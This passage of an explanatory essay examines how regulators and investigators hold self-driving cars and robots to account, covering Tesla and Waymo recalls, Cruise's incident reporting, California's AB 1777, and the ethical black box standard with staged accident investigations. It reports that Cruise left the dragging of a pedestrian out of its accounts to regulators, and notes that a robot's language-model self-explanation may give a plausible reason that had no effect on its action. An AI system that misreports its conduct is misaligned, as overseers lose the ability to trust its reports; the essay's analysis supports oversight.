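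A car that detects no pedestrians may have missed one, so these conditions did not rule out harm, though Tesla could have argued that they made it unlikely and that many people roll through empty junctions. A complete stop gives the cameras and the supervising driver another moment to notice a child. The rolling stop removed that protection when the car had failed to see somebody. The setting also let the driver accept that risk for people outside the car.

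Any driver with the feature could find the setting without seeing Tesla's logs, yet it remained available for 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla tells owners that it acted "proactively", though it made the decision only after the two meetings with NHTSA.

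After the fix, an owner could easily see whether the option was gone, but its absence did not prove that the cars would always stop. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same feature, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the faults.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. On 22 September 2025, one of them came to a school bus in Atlanta that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side, was extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near the children and continued down the road past its other side. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals.

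NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought earlier, similar incidents were very likely. Waymo's monitoring had flagged an event on the same date as the Atlanta incident. It may be the same event, although Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped.

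In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had to keep cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but also had to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path.

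The new predictions triggered the fault, but a poor prediction led to a violation because the software gave avoiding an obstruction priority over staying stopped. Waymo removed that priority, which in a rulebook would amount to swapping two rules. The feature for avoiding obstructions was older than the August release, and Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before, so a regulator who tested the cars in July might have found nothing wrong. That is a good reason to repeat such tests after every update, including updates that don't change a rule.

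Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company validated a fix itself and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall required no further work because the cars already had the fix.

A school district provided the first outside check on the fix. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film cars passing the stop arm, and the district reports violations to the police. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a district spokesperson says that Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after announcing the fix. Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November,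 so at least eight of Austin's 20 came later or had another cause.

The August release may not explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before the release must have had a different cause.

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the area while children were getting on and off buses. Its letter, quoted in Government Technology, describes a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. According to the district, Waymo refused. The district could show that Waymo's cars had passed the buses, but it had no access to the records that would explain why, and no control over when or where the cars drove.

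### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A later incident had quite a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car without driving it. Another vehicle passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it.

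In this case the car had followed the norm and sent a person a sensible question, but the person gave the wrong answer. Changing the priority between the two norms would therefore not have helped. Footage from the bus camera could not be used to tell this cause from the earlier one, because in both cases it would have shown only a Waymo car passing a stopped bus.

A safer procedure would require a second assistant to confirm any "No" about a school bus. A car would sometimes wait needlessly behind a parked bus, but that seems a minor drawback when children may be crossing.

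In early November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The causes may include other mistakes by remote assistants, in which case children would have remained at risk even if the software fix worked.

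Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car receives a citation only if an officer or a camera catches it. The NTSB was still investigating the probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

### What Waymo's safety figures count

Waymo answered the reports about school buses partly with statistics, claiming in December 2025 that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company has since claimed 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer serious ones.

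If these figures are right, they are a strong argument for letting the cars drive. But they measure crashes, and Waymo says none of the school bus violations led to one. More such violations would not have changed either percentage, as long as the cars hit nobody.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the violations were safe. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded about 24 of them. If each had carried an independent probability $p$ of a collision, the chance of getting through all 24 without one would be $(1-p)^{24}$, and

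$$(1-p)^{24} \geq 0.05 \quad\text{whenever}\quad p \leq 0.117.$$

So the clean record rules out only a risk above about 12% per violation, with 95% confidence. The true risk is probably far lower, but nobody would accept a risk anywhere near 12% for driving past children.

Waymo also claims to be safer than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. His point about human drivers fits the January incident, in which five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles.

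However, this comparison doesn't account for how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. About 24 violations in half a school year would be 48 in a full year, or roughly 0.5% of 10,000. At that rate, Waymo did better than human drivers only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. Peña's statement that Waymo handles thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide doesn't establish its share in Austin. The calculation also assumes that cameras and police catch both kinds of driver equally often.

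On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model compares reactions in "this same situation", which presumably includes the same starting speed. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed below 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

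### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's own cameras had filmed the collision, but the company left the dragging out of its account to regulators.

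A driver who has hit somebody must stop and stay there. After some collisions, Cruise's software instead pulled the car over out of traffic. That is reasonable after a minor scrape, but here the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was underneath the car. The cause was therefore mainly this perception error, combined with a rule that let the car move despite it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month so that they would stay stopped after similar crashes.

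The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, withdrew Cruise's permission to operate them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, attributes this to claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise gave a milder account, reporting that staff had tried to play the whole video and relied on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

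The difference matters for judging Cruise's intentions, but either way the regulator depended on the company to point out what had happened. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid another $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

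Cruise never tested the repaired software in driverless service in California, because it didn't regain its permit and General Motors closed the robotaxi business.

California requires a data recorder in these cars. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a device that stores information about the car's sensors for the 30 seconds *before* a collision. A recorder that did only this would have stopped at the impact and missed the dragging. It would also have kept no data on the school bus incidents, because they involved no collision. A better requirement would cover the minutes after a crash and let regulators demand data for reported violations.

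### A notice in place of a ticket

A police officer who stops a driverless car has nobody to hand a ticket to. California's answer is a law known as AB 1777, passed in 2024, which created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". It works like this:

1. An officer sees a driverless car break the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance, and writes a notice with the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate.
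2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, with the registration and insurance papers.
3. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it as a clear danger to others.
4. The DMV may then request video and driving data, including the car's speed, its distance from anything in its path, and its steering and braking commands.

The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the notices, but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July. The later date is almost certainly right, because under California *Vehicle Code section 38752* the notices could not begin until the DMV had issued regulations, which it adopted on 28 April 2026.

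The DMV's access to driving data is an improvement because the data could reveal causes of a violation that a bus camera can't. The way notices reach the DMV is much weaker. Police don't have to send the department a copy, and the Assembly's paper finds it unclear how police could check that the company had forwarded it. After the Cruise case, it seems unwise to rely on a company to pass on complaints against itself. Sending each notice to the DMV and the manufacturer at the same time would be an easy remedy.

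The notice also has no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and eventually lose their licence. The manufacturer may contest the notice, and the law does not treat it as evidence that the car is unsafe. The statute requires an officer to have "observed" the violation, and it is uncertain whether watching a school bus video counts. If it doesn't, officers could not issue notices for most violations of the kind that Austin recorded.

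The DMV can do more than issue notices. Before 2026 its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now restrict how many cars a company runs, or where, when and in what weather they drive.

The department has used this power against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. In June, it filed a recall covering 3,871 driving systems (NHTSA,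 2026). Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in other states.

Waymo judged its own fix for the school bus problem and then told the regulator. It can no longer decide on its own to return its cars to freeways. That ban stays until the DMV is satisfied with the evidence, though much of the evidence will still come from Waymo.

Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the number per million miles fell. A regulator deciding on fleet size needs both the total and the rate, since safer cars can still cause more crashes in a city if there are many more of them.

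AB 1777 also gives local emergency officials limited control over the cars. They can declare an area closed, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. A school district has no comparable power to close the street around a bus. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. The DMV used to learn of such stoppages from social media and the news, but companies now have to report them.

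### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised for the road as self-driving only if a company becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and answers for how it drives. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control, but keeps other duties such as insurance. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

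The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false or misleading safety information. That would directly address conduct like Cruise's. But much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, focus on record-keeping. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data store that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The UN has since prepared a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with duties to monitor cars in service and report safety problems.

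The log in Regulation 157 is useful when a driver and a manufacturer each blame the other. It would be much less useful to the school district in Austin, which already knew the software was in control and needed to know why the car had moved.

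## An event recorder for robots and a staged accident investigation

A robot in a home may leave even less evidence than the Waymo cars that passed Austin's school buses, since nobody films it and its manufacturer may not have kept any data. In 2017 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one.

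The black box is a device or software module that stores what the robot's sensors detected, what its software decided (ideally with the reasons) and which commands went to its motors, all with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the black box, so the black box cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

### What the draft standard records

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published draft 0.1 of an open standard for the recorder, which anybody may use without a fee. The draft covers only the data and its format, as Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, acknowledges. It has no rules on who may read the records, of which there are three types:

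| Record | Number kept | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | one | the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder, and contact details for a responsible person |
| Data data (DD) | one | how many robot records there are, and the dates of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data (RD) | as many as fit | sensor readings, motor positions, users' commands, decisions |

If the memory has room for $n$ robot records, the recorder fills places 1 to $n$ and then starts again at 1. The $k$-th record therefore goes to place

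$$((k-1) \bmod n) + 1.$$

At one record every two seconds, a memory with room for 43,200 records holds the last 24 hours. The draft has no command that freezes the memory after an accident. If the robot keeps working, new records gradually overwrite the evidence, so somebody has to switch the robot off or copy the data in time.

The draft includes this sample record from a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

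| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `RD` | a robot data record |
| `recS 017:00000nnn` | it has 17 fields; `nnn` stands for the number of characters |
| `ebbD 2022:04:20` and `ebbT 16:40:20:000` | the date and time of the record |
| `batL 255` | battery level |
| `actV 001:-175.54` and `actV 002:102.09` | measured angles of the left and right wheels |
| `irSe 006:0.23` and `irSe 007:0.15` | readings from infrared sensors 6 and 7; the other six all read 0.05 |
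| `decC 0020:obstacle detected` | decision number 20, and the reason for it |
| `wifi 1:255` | connected, with a good signal |
| `chkS CFA3569A` | a checksum, calculated from the rest of the record to reveal errors |

According to a comment beside the sample, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. The record contains only the code 0020, and each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes. An investigator would need the list of codes and a plan showing where sensors 6 and 7 are, and so would still depend on the manufacturer despite the standard format.

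The sample leaves out the time on the robot's own clock, which the draft requires because the two clocks may differ. That is a small slip in a first draft. A more serious weakness is that the sensor, motor and decision fields are all optional, so a manufacturer could comply with records that contain little more than the time. A manufacturer that does log a decision may still leave the reason blank.

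The checksum also protects poorly against tampering. It detects accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would be better for a record that may be used to decide who was at fault.

The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and each user command separately when it arrives. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels one metre between sensor records and five metres between images. The factory robot in the earlier example needed 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so an emergency stop could begin and end between two records. Recording more often after a bump or sudden stop would help.

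### Rose's fall

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents a fictional case to show how investigators might use such a recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor, and the robot has not called anyone.

| Source | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rose | She climbed on a chair and slipped, and remembers nothing after that. |
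| Neighbour | She does not recall seeing the robot. |
| Paramedic | The robot was moving around aimlessly. |
| Cleaner | She wiped the robot all over with disinfectant, as the complex required, and noticed nothing unusual. |
| Black box | The robot's connection to the home's central hub had failed on and off for 24 hours, including when Rose fell. Data from the camera and other navigation sensors was faulty. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times. There was no record of a fall. |

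The investigators use why-because analysis, which links events into a graph of causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They find two accidents, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm, and conclude that the robot did not cause the fall.

Several things went wrong with the alarm. The robot was too far away to hear Rose, its sensors were damaged (almost certainly by the disinfectant), she had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and the connection was lost. Only the lost connection was enough to prevent the alarm by itself. The bracelet also worked through the hub, so wearing it would not have helped. Undamaged sensors could have detected the fall, but the robot still could not have called anyone. The first recommendation is therefore a backup link over the mobile phone network. The second is that the robot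 should report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose.

The case also shows that an audit based only on a robot's own log can miss a failure. Suppose ALMI's rule R3 had required Rose's robot to call for help within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. The robot never detected one, so an auditor who compared the log with the rule would find no violation. The auditor could learn of the failure only from outside evidence, here from the neighbour and the paramedic.

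### Acting out the accident

RoboTIPS, the project behind this work, later staged the scenario with a Pepper robot. In a pilot at the Bristol lab in April 2022, five colleagues played the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and house manager. All five were men, so the resident, Rose, was renamed Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two investigators from Oxford then inspected the scene, questioned the others and read the robot's data. The project ran the full event in July with new investigators.

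RoboTIPS (2025) reports that both teams correctly worked out the robot's role. This is encouraging but hard to assess, because the project's accounts give few details of the investigators' conclusions. Also, an analysis of the same scenario had already appeared in the 2020 chapter.

A second investigation, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become addicted to a robot dog that a software virus had altered. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used testimony and the black box to find the cause of the dog's behaviour.

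### An argument in a warehouse

The third event, in February 2024, is the best documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a powered upper-body frame that helps its wearer lift. The frame's black box recorded 12 values every second. Six were muscle signals from the upper arms and the resulting commands, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

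Volunteers played six roles. In the scenario, Paul wears the exoskeleton and lifts boxes onto high shelves while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. After Mike goes home, Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working unsupervised. A box then falls on his face. A second supervisor finds him unconscious, and the paramedic cannot move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

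Paul says afterwards that the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement. Neither the manager nor the second supervisor saw the box fall.

The log supported Paul's account, because every value dropped to zero at the time of the accident. Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence" that the exoskeleton had lost power. Yet they also recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working, because a faulty recorder could produce zeros too. This log had no heartbeat, so the conclusion also depended on Paul's account and the paramedic's evidence of the stiff arm.

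The log did not show why the power was lost, because none of the 12 values was a battery level. The organisers had deliberately disconnected the power while Paul was not lifting anything. In a real case, investigators would want to know whether the scuffle had damaged a cable.

The investigators never established whether Paul had pushed Mike. The elbow data showed no movement during the scuffle, which suggests that he had not. But they had little confidence in this conclusion, because a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors. Even complete data might not have settled the question, since a person can push with a shoulder or a stiff arm, and a recorder that takes one reading a second could miss a quick shove. The exoskeleton also has no sensor that measures whether a push was deliberate.

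The investigators found the muscle-sensor data hard to understand and wanted software that could plot it or play it back. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. However, they warned that starting with the log is risky because it can be persuasive but incomplete.

The staged investigation shows that investigators can use a log to resolve a question that witness accounts leave open. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because the project ran only a few investigations and every team had a log. Having a second team interview the witnesses without seeing the log would have provided a comparison with little extra work.

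### Five ratings for one care robot

A recorder is mainly for investigators, and other people need different information. The current edition of the IEEE 7001 standard is still *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021). *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft, explains that the standard rates a system's transparency separately for each of five groups of people, from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property each level requires.

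The features below describe a hypothetical care robot. The ratings are rough, and an assessor would have to check the exact requirements for each level.

| Group | What the robot offers | What is missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | answers "why did you do that?" | cannot answer "what would you do if I fell?" | middle |
| Bystanders | identifies itself as a machine | no warning that it records them | low |
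| Safety certifiers | a specification and test reports | source code, and the materials to repeat the tests | low |
| Accident investigators | a black box with sensor data and decision codes | reasons for the decisions | middle |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | proof that the maker has a certified quality system | an ethical risk assessment | low |

Separate ratings for each group prevent a helpful explanation for the user from making up for secretly filming the cleaner. A care home could also set a minimum rating for each group before buying a robot. But assessors should watch real users try the features, since an answer that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a person with dementia.

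### When the log contains no reasons

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives an example of a log with reasons. In it, a robot stopped because it had detected a worker 1.5 m away and estimated the collision risk at 0.70. The log also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. It lists the steps from the laser scan to the decision. An auditor can compare all this with the robot's safety rules without seeing the details of any learned model.

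A log like this would also help find bad rules. For the rehabilitation patient with the sore knee, it would have recorded that the pain condition was true and that the robot moved on to the next exercise anyway. A nurse could then have reported the fault.

However, the explanation does not cover why one step classified a cluster of laser points as a pedestrian. If that step had classified the worker as a coat stand, the log would show the wrong label but not the reason for it.

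The gap is much larger if a single learned model turns laser scans directly into wheel commands. The log then contains a scan and a command to stop, with nothing in between. Investigators could run the model again with altered scans, for example with the worker moved back to 2 m, and see when the command changed. They would need the complete input and the exact model version. The 2022 draft guarantees neither, because sensor fields and the robot's version number are optional. There is also only one meta data record, so a software update could replace the old version number.

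Some robots can now describe their own behaviour in words. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues consider what this means for accident investigations. Investigators should probably treat these descriptions like witness statements and check them against the sensor data, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the robot's action.

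### Who may open the record

An image in the draft's timing example takes 307,200 bytes. Saving one every ten seconds produces about 2.7 GB a day, and the draft's text format doubles that. A 32 GB memory card would hold six days of pictures from inside someone's home. Rose's recorder also logged where she and her visitors were, which could reveal how often she got up at night.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends processing data on the robot where possible, limiting how long it keeps identifiable records, and showing a light while it records. It also recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete their personal data. These are good defaults, but users could delete evidence, including evidence they need themselves, so deletion should pause for the hours around an accident. The light would show the cleaner that the robot is recording, but it would not give her a way to refuse.

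One way to reduce the conflict is to split the record. The most useful evidence was the state of the connection in Rose's case and the loss of power in Paul's, and neither required images or sound. Rose and the maintenance engineer could see this kind of technical data at any time. The recorder could encrypt images, sound and people's locations, and release them only after an accident, to an independent investigator and with the consent of Rose or her representative. It should also log each access so that Rose can check who has looked.

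The 2020 chapter proposes including a senior manager from the place of the accident and one of the manufacturer's engineers on the investigation team. Their knowledge is necessary, but it would be better to question them as witnesses, because in Rose's case the complex had ordered the disinfectant and the manufacturer had made the alarm depend on one connection. The chapter also points out that air accident investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people. Without a similar rule, Paul's employer could use the log to discipline him over the scuffle.

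### Rights and duties in European law

The EU Data Act has applied since September 2025. It gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and to have it sent to someone else, such as an independent expert. A user is broadly anyone who owns or rents the product or receives a related service. If Rose had bought the robot, she could demand its data. If the complex had rented it, the complex would clearly be a user, and Rose's position would be less certain. The cleaner would not be a user in either case, though she could request the data about herself under the GDPR. It is unclear whether the right extends to the robot's decisions, because the Act does not generally cover information that a company derives through further processing.

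The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that make their operation traceable. Providers and professional users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A recorder that overwrites its data every day would need a copy stored elsewhere, and that copy would also need protection from hackers. According to the National Law Review, these duties have been postponed and will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would probably include a care robot if it counts as high-risk at all.

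CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, repeats the Act's definition of a "deployer", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care home would therefore have a deployer's duties, but a family would not. The draft has sections on logging hazardous situations and possible substantial modifications, which may help investigators trace a fault to an update.

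CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and lists a publication date of May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. The European draft applies to every sector, so it is unlikely to specify how often a care robot should record data from its wheels.

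The ethical black box standard could fill in such details, but it has made less progress. Winfield promised further drafts in 2022, and none seems to have appeared by early 2025. In May 2025, ISO announced plans for a standard on humanoid robots. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future robot standards require black boxes that record sensor input, and if possible the robot's reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. That recording would have been too short in Rose's case, because her robot's connection had been failing for 24 hours and the robot failed to call for help after she fell.
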